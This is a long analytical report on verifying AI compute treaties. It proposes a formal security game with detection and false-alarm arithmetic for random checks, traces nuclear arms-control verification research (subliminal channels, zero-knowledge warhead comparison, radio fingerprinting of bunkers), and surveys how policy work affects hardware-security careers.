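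Monfared, Ansari and their co-authors work at universities, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML, so the explanation that nobody has stated a threat model in academic form needs correcting. The field still lacks one that is both complete enough to test and shared by several groups, and some evidence suggests that this matters. Several of the computer-security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that the treaty scenarios differ from their usual threat models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft posted on an online forum, attributes slow progress in AI verification partly to a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision.

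The lack of an agreed threat model probably isn't much of a barrier to a determined designer. Writing one takes a few pages, and Cankaya and colleagues wrote their own. The gap may matter more to attackers, who need a specific security claim to disprove. If a designer says only that a scheme provides "useful signals", an attack on it proves little. This could be one reason why nobody in the census published an attack on a verification scheme. The scarcity of papers could also have caused the gap, because a field with so few authors has had little need to agree on definitions.

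### A candidate game

Cryptographers often define security as a game. They state what the attacker may do and what counts as winning, and call a system secure if no permitted strategy wins too often. The following game combines elements from the models above. Its figures are illustrative, and negotiators would have to choose their own.

Before play begins, the prover and the verifier agree on five numbers:

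- *Q* is the prohibited quantity of computation, for example 10,000 chip-months. One chip-month is one AI chip running for a month, so about 3,300 chips would reach *Q* in three months.
- *T* is the deadline for detection, for example 30 days after the prover reaches *Q*.
- *d* is the required probability of detection, for example 0.9.
- *a* is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm in a year, for example 0.01.
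- *L* is the most that the verifier may learn about the prover's secrets, in bits.

They also agree on which parts to trust, such as a standard hash function or a piece of optical fibre, and on limits to each side's resources. For example, the prover might have 300 specialists and the right to keep every device for five years, while the verifier might have 20 inspections a year. The designs of all shared equipment are public, and the prover may have manufactured the AI chips.

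The prover then declares some chips and computations, and may run any computation, declared or not. It may open any device in its possession. The verifier chooses checks at random, and the prover cannot predict them. A refused check counts as failed. Baker and colleagues note a similar principle in nuclear verification, where inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate has something to hide. At the end of each period, the verifier either accepts or raises an alarm.

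A scheme is secure if it meets three conditions:

Pr(alarm by the deadline *T*, if the prover runs at least *Q*) ≥ *d*

Pr(alarm in a year, if the prover complies) ≤ *a*

Information that the verifier gains beyond its verdict ≤ *L*

The first condition has to hold for every way of cheating within the prover's resources, and the third has to hold for everything a dishonest verifier might try. A full version needs a fourth condition for sabotage, such as a limit on how much computing time the verifier can make the prover lose. An attacker can defeat the scheme by breaking any one of these conditions, so a paper on how to trick the verifier into accusing an honest state would count as an attack just as much as a paper on how to hide a training run.

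The leakage limit is the crudest part. A 256-bit encryption key might be worth far more than a million bits of old chatbot conversations, so the two sides would probably want a separate limit for each kind of secret. The limits on resources are also hard to test. If a team of five fails to break an enclosure in six months, 300 people might still break it in five years. Testing can only show that a scheme is insecure, as with most physical security.

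Few authors could analyse the whole game in one paper. They could limit their analysis to declared data centres, or to one device and one dishonest party, as long as they stated that limit. Somebody designing the whole regime would then combine the results.

### How far random checks go

Sampling is the easiest part of the game to calculate. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of false records and *k* is the number of random checks. The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that each one always recognises a false record. With *p* at 0.001, the 3,200 checks in their example all miss with probability 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the chance of detection is 96%. As a rule of thumb, a 90% chance takes 2.3/*p* checks, which is about 2,300 here, and a violation one-tenth the size would take ten times as many.

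The formula covers only records that exist, so checking declared records will never find a hidden data centre that produces none, whatever the value of *k*. If a regime detects false records 96% of the time and hidden data centres 20% of the time, a sensible cheat builds a hidden data centre, and the regime is only about 20% effective. *How to Catch a GPU* illustrates how hard such sites are to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no publicly known owner.

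A large violation can also leave few false records. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 10,000 chip-months of secret training over three months would use about 3% of the computing. But the trained model might be only a terabyte, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such a data centre could send and receive up to 1,260 petabytes a year. If the prover disguised the model as ordinary answers, and all records were about the same size, fewer than one record in a million would be false. Spreading 3,200 checks over the year would then give only about a 0.25% chance of catching the prover. A 90% chance would take nearly three million checks, which might be feasible because computers would do the checking. A verifier would do better to check how the computing was used as well as what data left the building.

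Checks can also fail when the prover has done nothing wrong, perhaps because a disk broke or a repeated calculation came out slightly differently. Suppose this happens in one check in 1,000. If a single failure triggers an alarm, 3,200 checks will produce a false alarm for an honest prover 96% of the time, which is also the chance of catching a prover who falsified one record in 1,000. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, honest failures would have to be rarer than about three in a million checks.

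The verifier can do better by tolerating a few failures. Suppose that honest records fail one time in 10,000, and that a cheat falsifies one record in 1,000, as before. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks and raises an alarm only if at least five fail, it will catch the cheat 98.5% of the time and accuse an honest prover about 0.4% of the time. This works because false records are ten times as common as honest failures. The smuggled model's records would be far rarer than honest failures, so the method would not work there. Software that gives identical results every time would reduce honest failures and so improve detection, as well as closing a hidden channel.

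Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond to an alarm in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only later demanding that a data centre pause its work. Negotiators could accept a fairly high rate of false alarms at the first stage if the later stages were reliable.

Nobody knows the error rates of many proposed methods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. Classifiers based on power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to deceive them. Even 95% accuracy against a state would be too low for an alarm based on a single reading.

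Timing affects the result too. If the verifier spreads its 3,200 checks evenly over a year, only about 267 fall in any one month. If a violation lasts a month and falsifies one record in 1,000 in that time, those checks have a 23% chance of detecting it before the month ends. Later checks on the stored records could raise that chance, but only after the violation had ended.

### Quantities and deadlines from nuclear safeguards

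The IAEA has used versions of *Q* and *T* for decades. It sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into part of a weapon. They are one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Baker and colleagues based their subgoals for AI verification on an IAEA framework.

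Negotiators of an AI treaty would have trouble keeping *Q* fixed. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI capability. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, but that verification could give them time to prepare defences. A treaty might therefore have to lower *Q* every few years. Halving *Q* might only mean doubling the number of checks inside a declared data centre, but it would also make hidden facilities harder to detect, in ways that more checking may not fix. Papers on treaty verification should therefore report how well a scheme works across a range of quantities, since a result for a single *Q* could soon be out of date.

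Detection deadlines would also have to differ from the IAEA's. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, which gives the IAEA some time. A trained AI model is ready to use at once, and its owner can copy it to another building within hours. A deadline of 30 days after the prover reaches *Q* might be soon enough to punish a violation, but it would often be too late to prevent one. To stop a three-month training run after the first month, the verifier would have to detect it when the prover had used only a third of *Q*. If the number of false records grew in proportion to the computing, detecting the run that early would take roughly three times as many checks.

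## Why did nuclear arms control attract security researchers?

Nuclear arms control offered security researchers well-defined problems, government money, and partners who knew what inspectors needed. Even so, it attracted only a handful of them. Some of their ideas were published at top security conferences, but since 2014 most papers on working devices have appeared in general science journals.

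### A sensor on the other side's soil

The earliest of this work comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. To check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests, each country would bury seismic sensors in the other's territory. The monitoring country would need to know that the readings were genuine, while the host country would need to know that the sensors were sending only seismic readings.

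Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig out the tube would probably set off the seismometers.

The data were harder to protect, because the host couldn't tell what the sensor was sending if the readings were encrypted, but could forge readings if it had the key. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that uses two different keys. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host receives only the matching decryption key, so the host can read every message before passing it on but can't write one. Each message also contains a fixed pattern. In one example, a 64-bit message consists of 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. A forger without the encryption key can only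 guess, and a guess decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros about once in 65,536 attempts.

Two refinements guard against bad faith. A country might disown an embarrassing reading by claiming a defector had leaked the key, so the sensor would generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. The builder might also hide something in the sensor, so one side would build several and the other would take some apart.

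By 1988, after nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons considered the problem of making treaty-verification data trustworthy solved. His paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* assumes that both parties are deceitful. The scheme chains several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Cankaya and colleagues aimed for much the same property in their data-centre gateway.

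Simmons published some of this work in 1983 as "Verification of Treaty Compliance Revisited" at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The symposium gave the paper a Test of Time award in 2019. Simmons also helped found the IACR, which now runs CHES.

### A hidden message in a missile count

Simmons's best-known discovery was a way to cheat in such a system. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's account, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would send a single signed bit indicating whether a missile was there. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so if the Soviet Union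 could hide them in the signature, it would know which silos to target.

Simmons showed how a sensor could hide information in its messages. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either one. The host decrypts each message and finds nothing wrong. The receiver works out which key the sensor used, and reads the first key as 0 and the second as 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

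Some digital signatures can hide far more, because they use a new random number each time. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret number *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random *r*, computes *x* = ω^*r* in a finite field with *p* elements, where ω is a public number, and finds the *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check it using public information. But a receiver who also knows *u* can rearrange the equation to recover *r*:

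*r* = *y*⁻¹(*m* − *ux*) (mod *p* − 1).

A dishonest signer can therefore replace the random *r* with a secret message. The secret message can be as long as the open one, and the signature still passes every check.

Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme without random choices, such as RSA. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway uses jointly generated random numbers for the same purpose.

The history is less certain than the mathematics. The United States never carried out the silo plan, and Simmons blamed high costs. A reader of ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) doubted that SALT II, the arms agreement usually linked to the story, limited Minuteman missiles in the way described.

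Simmons found a flaw in a scheme that nobody had deployed, and the discovery started a line of research because ordinary digital signatures had the same flaw. Researchers who attack proposed AI verification schemes could also find an audience if their attacks work on other systems.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

American and Russian agreements limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could tally by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead from a fake without revealing its design.

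The traditional answer is an "information barrier", an electronic device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. Both sides then have to trust the electronics. The inspector could have built in a leak, or the host a switch that turns the light green. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser) notes that in practice the host would usually supply the device, which makes it extremely difficult for the inspector to trust.

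Alexander Glaser, an arms-control researcher at Princeton, described this problem over lunch to David Dobkin, a computer scientist, who recognised it as a job for a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser went on to work with the cryptographer Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft Research, and Robert Goldston of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, their 2014 paper in *Nature*, describes a method that avoids measuring anything secret.

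Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, say 30, without revealing the number.

1. Alice secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets, so that each bucket and cup together make 100.
2. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket.
3. Alice empties the cups into the buckets.
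4. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket and accepts if both totals are 100. He would see the same totals whatever number the cups held, so he doesn't learn it.

Suppose the second cup holds only 25. Alice could put 70 marbles in one bucket and 75 in the other, but half the time Bob would pair them the wrong way round and count 105 and 95. He would catch her and also learn that the cups differed by five. Over *n* rounds, the chance that she goes undetected is (1/2)^*n*, or about 3% after five rounds.

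In the real protocol, the marbles are neutrons and the buckets are arrays of detectors. The host preloads each array with a "negative" of the reference warhead, so each detector starts with the count that the warhead will block. The inspector chooses which array goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. After equal doses of neutrons, every detector should show about the count it would have reached with nothing in the way, but if the item is a fake, a visible image remains.

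Many rounds with real warheads would be expensive, but one round is enough for a large batch. To compare 25 warheads with a reference, the host prepares 26 negatives and the inspector assigns one at random to each item. If one warhead is a fake and the host has prepared a special negative for it, the two have only a 1 in 26 chance of being paired, so the inspector has a 96% chance of exposing the fake.

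The *Nature* paper relied on simulations. Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the comparison with real neutrons. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics for either side to corrupt.

Nuclear engineers at MIT developed a rival method, described in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). It scrambles the measurement physically, much as a hash scrambles data, and can distinguish isotopes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test of the core measurement and explains that a well-chosen hoax could have fooled the original Princeton method, because fast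 neutrons pass through different isotopes in much the same way. But the MIT method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the scrambled measurements, and how much information these leak is uncertain.

Cryptographers also took up the subject. Philippe, Barak and Glaser credit Fisch, Freund and Naor with the first attempt at a formal theory of such physical proofs, which appeared in 2014 at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference.

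### Proving a physical fact from a distance

Inspectors can't always visit, and a sensor they leave behind is under the host's control. In *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*, Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015) asked how a prover could convince a distant verifier of a physical fact over an ordinary digital connection. They considered three kinds of fact: that an object has a certain temperature, that two objects are a certain distance apart, and that somebody has irreversibly altered or destroyed an object.

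In their method, the verifier prepares a "witness object" and gives it to the prover beforehand. For temperature, this could be a circuit whose responses depend on both its temperature and tiny manufacturing variations. The verifier records its responses at various temperatures, keeps the record secret, and later sends a challenge. The response should match the record for the temperature that the prover claims. This requires neither a secret key at the prover's site nor a tamper-resistant sensor that the verifier trusts. *Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014), which describes an earlier version, allows the prover to open, inspect and alter the object using any current technology. The security comes from how hard it is to copy such a complicated object or predict its responses.

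Rührmair and colleagues tested the protocols based on circuits and on light-scattering materials. They also proposed some based on quantum systems but did not build them.

IEEE S&P, a top security conference, accepted the paper with only proof-of-concept experiments to support a new kind of design. The abstract doesn't mention treaties. The following year Glaser, Philippe and colleagues (2016), in *The Application of Virtual Proofs of Reality to Nuclear Safeguards*, worked out how inspectors could use the idea. GPU fingerprinting and devices that clean network traffic also began as general security research and were later applied to verification.

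### The radio fingerprint of a room

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) combined arms-control and hardware-security research. Its eight authors included Glaser, Philippe, Barak, Rührmair and Christof Paar, who had organized the first CHES workshop with Çetin Kaya Koç. Its goal was to check that nobody had removed a warhead from a storage bunker. Stored warheads made up about 70% of the world's total, or roughly 9,000 weapons, and no arms-control agreement covered them.

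If one antenna sends a radio signal into a closed room and another receives it, the signal arrives by many paths after bouncing off the walls and everything inside. Moving any object changes the received signal, so it serves as a fingerprint of the room. But the host could record the fingerprint once and keep replaying it to hide later changes.

Tobisch and colleagues prevent this with 20 small aluminium mirrors that motors can rotate. Each combination of mirror positions gives the room a different fingerprint. The inspector visits once, installs the equipment and seals the room. She then tries a large number of random combinations, records the fingerprints and keeps the list secret. After she leaves, she regularly sends the host an unused combination from her list, and the host has to return the matching fingerprint quickly. She can also send random combinations that aren't on her list.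 The host can't tell these from the real tests, so they keep it busy.

They built a prototype in a steel container 6 metres long, with empty oil drums in place of warheads. A fingerprint consists of the signal's strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz. The difference between two fingerprints **a** and **b** is

d(**a**, **b**) = √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²),

where the sum runs over the 100 frequencies. Changes in temperature and humidity mean that the same combination never gives exactly the same fingerprint twice. Tobisch and colleagues measured this natural variation over four weeks and set the threshold for a mismatch at its mean plus three standard deviations. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre was enough to cross the threshold. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed the fingerprint as much as taking it out of the container.

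They considered several ways for the host to cheat:

- It could record every combination. A mirror has to turn about 44 degrees to make a reliably detectable difference, so each has at least eight useful positions, which gives 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take about 15 billion years.
- It could build an identical room. The inspector can make this harder by bringing in objects that are difficult to copy, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil.
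- It could simulate the radio waves. Even for the small container, this would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly 1,000 times more than the largest simulations of the time.
- It could train a neural network to predict fingerprints from mirror positions.

The neural network is the most serious threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained one on up to 1.28 million measured examples, and it couldn't fool the inspector with 16 to 20 mirrors. But its errors shrank steadily as the training data grew. Extending the trend, they estimated that an attacker would need about 3 million examples (two weeks of continuous measurement) to defeat 16 mirrors and 11 million (eight weeks) to defeat 20.

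Eight weeks is short for a treaty that might last for years. More mirrors would help, since the data an attacker needs seem to grow as a power of the number of mirrors. If the trend between 16 and 20 mirrors continued, nearly 30 would resist attack for a year and about 40 for a decade, though two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. Better machine learning would shorten these times. Tobisch and colleagues expect only a constant-factor reduction, but a factor of ten would cut eight weeks to less than six days.

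The method also can't show that the drums, or warheads, were genuine to begin with. An inspector would have to establish that on the first visit, perhaps with a zero-knowledge comparison.

### Who published it, and who paid

The table groups the Princeton warhead papers together because they came from one project.

| Work | Where it appeared | Funders | Fields involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons's treaty work (1980s) | IEEE S&P, EUROCRYPT, *Proceedings of the IEEE* | US Department of Energy, through Sandia | Cryptography, seismic monitoring |
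| Princeton warhead project (2012–2016) | *Nature*, *Nature Communications* | Global Zero, US State and Energy Departments, Microsoft (in kind) | Arms control, cryptography, plasma physics |
| Rührmair and colleagues (2015) | IEEE S&P | Not identified | Hardware security, optics, quantum physics |
| Kemp and colleagues (2016) | *PNAS* | Not identified | Nuclear engineering |
| Tobisch and colleagues (2023) | *Nature Communications* | US Energy Department, DARPA, US Air Force, US National Science Foundation, German Research Foundation, Carnegie Corporation, Simons Foundation | Hardware security, cryptography, arms control |

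Most of the money came from governments, much of it from bodies responsible for weapons. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) also acknowledges early support for the Princeton project from Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. By 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, had committed $3.5 million over five years.

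General science journals also published later papers on devices from the same circle of researchers. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) described another MIT experiment and appeared in *Nature Communications*. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) borrowed the idea of a physically unclonable function from hardware security and appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

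### The three explanations in the light of this record

Top security venues have published some work relevant to nuclear arms control, which counts against the idea that they always reject designs for treaties. IEEE S&P accepted Simmons's paper in 1983 and still valued it 36 years later. CRYPTO published the theory of physical proofs in 2014, and IEEE S&P published the theory of virtual proofs in 2015. But these are only three papers in more than thirty years, and two of them presented general methods. Nobody outside the research teams knows whether they first sent the warhead and bunker papers to a security conference. They may have preferred *Nature* because it reaches far more readers. Designers of AI verification devices could try the same journals, but a network gateway made of familiar parts involves less new physics that might interest an editor.

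The threat-model explanation gets more support. Nuclear researchers could state their problem in a sentence: show that two objects are identical and reveal nothing else. Cryptography already had names for the requirements that a genuine warhead passes ("completeness") and a fake fails ("soundness"). Philippe, Barak and Glaser hoped that shared definitions would make it easier for universities, independent organisations and national laboratories to review each other's work and collaborate. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues report in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that Sandia specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control did review the protocol together. But Glaser and his colleagues presented their first protocol in 2012, two years before the formal theory, so the first designers didn't need a threat model to start, though having one probably helped others to join in.

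There is little evidence about the role of careers. Simmons worked for a laboratory whose work included treaty verification, and Paar was already a leader in his field. Tobisch took more of a risk by earning his doctorate on this subject. He then moved to industry, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, but his reasons may have had nothing to do with the topic.

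Personal contact may matter more than any of the three. Glaser came to cryptography through a lunch conversation, and he, Philippe and Barak later worked with the hardware-security researchers in Bochum. An arms-control specialist with a clear problem sought out security researchers, so they didn't have to find the problem themselves.

### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear researchers had institutions that expected to need verification and would pay for research on it in advance, even when no treaty required it. Some of the work was used. Sandia built the prototype for an inspection portal that the United States installed in the Soviet Union under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaty, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. AI has no comparable treaty, but much of the nuclear research also concerned agreements that had not taken effect. Nobody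 carried out the silo plan, and no treaty has required the zero-knowledge inspection of warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the comprehensive test ban treaty was not on track to enter into force.

The physical differences are harder to overcome. A warhead contains unusual materials that affect radiation in characteristic ways, and inspectors can compare it with another warhead of the same type. An AI chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted program or a forbidden one, and it usually keeps little trace of the calculation afterwards. Inspectors also have no reference object for a permitted training run. Taking a warhead out of a bunker leaves a gap, but a state can copy a trained model and leave the original in place.

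Tobisch and colleagues list data centres among the possible uses of their radio fingerprint. It could show that nobody had added or removed a server, but not what the servers were computing. Technicians in a working data centre also regularly replace failed parts, and each replacement would change the fingerprint. The method would work better for a sealed store of chips that a treaty required a state to leave unused.

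## Does policy-adjacent work harm a hardware-security career?

Nobody seems to have studied how policy work affects the careers of hardware-security researchers. Evidence from other fields suggests that universities often fail to reward policy work, which is a weaker claim than saying they punish it. It could harm a career by taking time from papers that count, producing results that evaluators ignore, or tying a researcher to a politically sensitive subject.

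The answer also depends on the kind of work. On a CV, a treaty verification paper at a top security conference counts like any other research paper. A briefing for officials or a report for a policy institute usually isn't peer reviewed, and most surveys of academics cover this second kind of work.

### How committees judge computer scientists

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American university departments, laboratories and companies, advises universities on hiring and promotion. Its latest advice, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), recommends that committees judge candidates by the quality and influence of their ideas instead of their number of papers. It treats a conference's reputation as useful but not conclusive evidence about a paper.

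A treaty device could do well under this advice, because Amato and colleagues count building something that does what nothing could do before as a scholarly contribution. But they list advising governments under service, along with reviewing for conferences and helping to set technical standards, and research universities generally give service less weight than research. A professor who built a prototype gateway and then explained it to diplomats would therefore get credit mainly for the prototype.

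A shorter memo by the same group, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), is a little more generous and includes law briefs and museum exhibits among the high-impact ways to share research. A committee could reasonably treat a technical report for treaty negotiators the same way.

Committees may not follow this advice. CRA recommended much the same in 2015, after interviewing the heads of more than 75 academic and industry units, according to the Computing Community Consortium. Informatics Europe's *CRA recommendations for hiring, promotion and tenure* reports that CRA suggested judging job candidates on their best one or two publications. Ten years later, Amato and colleagues describe a growing reliance on counting papers.

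Written promotion rules give a broader picture. Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. They weighted the results by each country's number of researchers:

| Criterion | Share of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
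| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
| Teaching | 93% |
| Research funding | 79% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Societal impact | 53% |
| Commercialisation and consultancy | 37% |
| Interdisciplinary work | 20% |

About half of the policies therefore give a candidate some basis for claiming credit for treaty work. The figures don't show how much credit, since a points system can mention societal impact but award almost nothing for it. Lim and colleagues found relatively little difference between disciplines, so the formal rules for engineers are probably similar. The rules for tenure, which usually comes earlier, may differ.

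A professor who won a large grant to work on AI treaty verification could also present the grant as an achievement under most of these policies, even before the project produced a paper.

### What CSRankings counts

*Computer Science Rankings* (CSRankings), a popular ranking of computer science departments, scores them by their professors' papers at selected conferences. In July 2026, it counted four security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS) and two cryptography conferences (CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT). It did not count CHES or HOST, the specialist venues for hardware security, so even core hardware-security papers published there don't add to a department's score. EURECOM's separate ranking of security research uses the same four security conferences.

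The table applies the list to work described in earlier sections.

| Where the work appeared | Example | Does CSRankings count it? |
|---|---|---|
| CHES journal | Most new masking schemes | No |
| HOST | The first clone of a physically unclonable function | No |
| USENIX Security | Sanctum, a secure processor design | Yes, under security |
| OSDI | Graviton, a trusted execution environment for GPUs | Yes, under operating systems |
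| ICML main proceedings | The data-centre gateway by Cankaya and colleagues | Yes, under machine learning |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | Ways to compare nuclear warheads | No |
| Institute reports and preprints | Most of the works in the census | No |

The ranking is clearly not biased against treaties as a subject, since it counts the one strict treaty verification paper in the census but would not count a paper on a new masking scheme in the CHES journal. However, it gives no credit for papers in the general science journals where the nuclear researchers published. According to its FAQ, its data come from dblp, which does not index *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS*.

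According to the FAQ, each conference must also roughly match the others in its area in submissions, selectivity and impact. HOST is smaller and less cited than IEEE S&P, so it would probably fail this test.

CSRankings also divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors, and a department receives only its own professors' shares. The study of radio fingerprints in bunkers had eight authors from several fields, so each would have earned an eighth of a credit even if CSRankings had counted the journal. Verification projects often need co-authors from policy or physics, and each one reduces the computer scientists' share.

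The way the ranking combines research areas creates another incentive. If a department has *c*ᵢ credits in area *i*, its average over *n* areas is

((*c*₁ + 1)(*c*₂ + 1) … (*c*ₙ + 1))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a department has 20 credits in security and 2 in design automation, which covers software for designing chips. One more security credit raises the product by about 5%, because the security factor rises from 21 to 22, while one more design automation credit raises it by a third, because that factor rises from 3 to 4. A hardware-security researcher could therefore help this department more by publishing at the Design Automation Conference than at USENIX Security, and wouldn't help it at all by publishing at HOST.

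When CSRankings was new, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) that researchers shape their careers around rankings, and that a ranking of top conferences is unfortunate for people whose work doesn't fit what programme committees like. He also complained that the site didn't count NDSS. It now does, so the list of conferences can change.

It is much less clear whether tenure committees use CSRankings. Its FAQ says the site is mainly for prospective graduate students. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, a list revised in April 2026, puts an asterisk next to conferences that CSRankings counts, so at least one department pays attention to the ranking. The list includes the CHES journal but doesn't give it the "Tier 1" label that CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT have, and it leaves out HOST. The list doesn't state whether anyone uses it in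 tenure decisions.

Other rankings are more favorable to CHES. The conference directory MyHuiban lists it as rated A by CORE, an Australasian ranking, and B by the China Computer Federation. How much a CHES paper helps a career may therefore depend on the country as well as the department.

### Do universities reward policy work?

The largest recent survey on this question covers social scientists. In 2024 the academic publisher Sage asked 1,805 of them, in more than 90 countries, whether their institution would promote or give tenure to a scholar for applying research outside academia. Only 37% said it would, according to Times Higher Education's *Policy impact undervalued by universities, say social scientists* (2025). About 28% thought this work would bring them more research money from their institution, and 30% said they received no recognition for it.

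These answers suggest that many universities don't reward this work. They don't show that anyone loses a promotion for doing it, except by having less time for work that is rewarded. People who feel unrewarded may also have been more likely to answer.

The same survey suggests that academics may underestimate how much their colleagues care about benefiting society. Social Science Space's *Free webinar empowering social and behavioral science researchers* (2026) reports that 92% of respondents thought the ultimate goal of research was to benefit society, but only 76% believed their peers agreed. A young researcher could avoid policy work for fear of disapproval that few colleagues feel. But that goal is easy to endorse in a survey, and the same people might still vote against a candidate with too few papers.

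There is less evidence on engineers. Bielefeldt and colleagues asked environmental engineering and science faculty about research done with local communities. Many expected evaluators to judge this research by the usual standards of journal papers and funding, while others felt that universities undervalued it. A treaty verification paper at a top conference wouldn't suffer under the usual standards, but a year spent writing briefings would look unproductive.

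*Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (Tomokiyo, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a career effect. It compares 101 researchers who helped write the World Health Organization's 2021 air quality guideline with 101 others, each matched to a guideline researcher by topic and by number of papers and citations as of 2015, the year before work on the guideline began. The guideline group was cited significantly more in international organisations' policy documents in 2020 and by other academics in 2022. Papers from collaborations formed during the project were especially well cited.

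This is evidence that policy work doesn't always hold researchers back, but it has weaknesses as evidence that policy work helps them. The organisation may have chosen people whose reputations were already rising, and matching on past citations would only partly correct for that. The researchers also wrote 55% of the academic papers that the guideline cites, so some of their extra policy citations may have come from their own guideline. More citations also don't necessarily lead to promotion.

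The timing matters for young academics because the academic advantage became significant only about six years after the work began, and many American professors face a tenure decision after roughly that long. Air-quality researchers also had an official body that wanted their results, while designers of AI treaty verification mostly have no such body.

*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008) also reports a positive link. Successful scientists may receive more invitations to speak in public, so the link doesn't show that engagement helped them.

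Some institutions are trying to change the incentives. *Changing promotion and tenure policy to institutionalize community-engaged scholarship and artistry* describes how a public university in the American Midwest rewrote its rules to credit work done with communities. Akerlof, Sisti and colleagues report that the number of American programmes offering scientists and engineers policy training and government placements has grown rapidly. Such programmes could help researchers learn policy work faster, but they can't make tenure committees value it.

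### Political exposure

Recent surveys show that many American academics worry about political attention. In Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, researchers from Arizona State University's SciOPS panel describe their survey of 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields including computer science and civil engineering. According to SciOPS, 55% said they had edited keywords in research proposals since January 2025, and 56% said research funding had fallen in that time.

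With 280 respondents, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. If the respondents were split evenly among the six fields the researchers name, fewer than 50 would be computer scientists, too few to say much about hardware security.

Political scientists show similar caution. Times Higher Education reports that in an April 2025 poll of 760 of them, about a fifth said they were avoiding some research topics. Among those who weren't US citizens, 78% were staying off social media. Foreign students and postdocs in a hardware-security laboratory may have the same worries, particularly if a project involves checking what their home country is doing.

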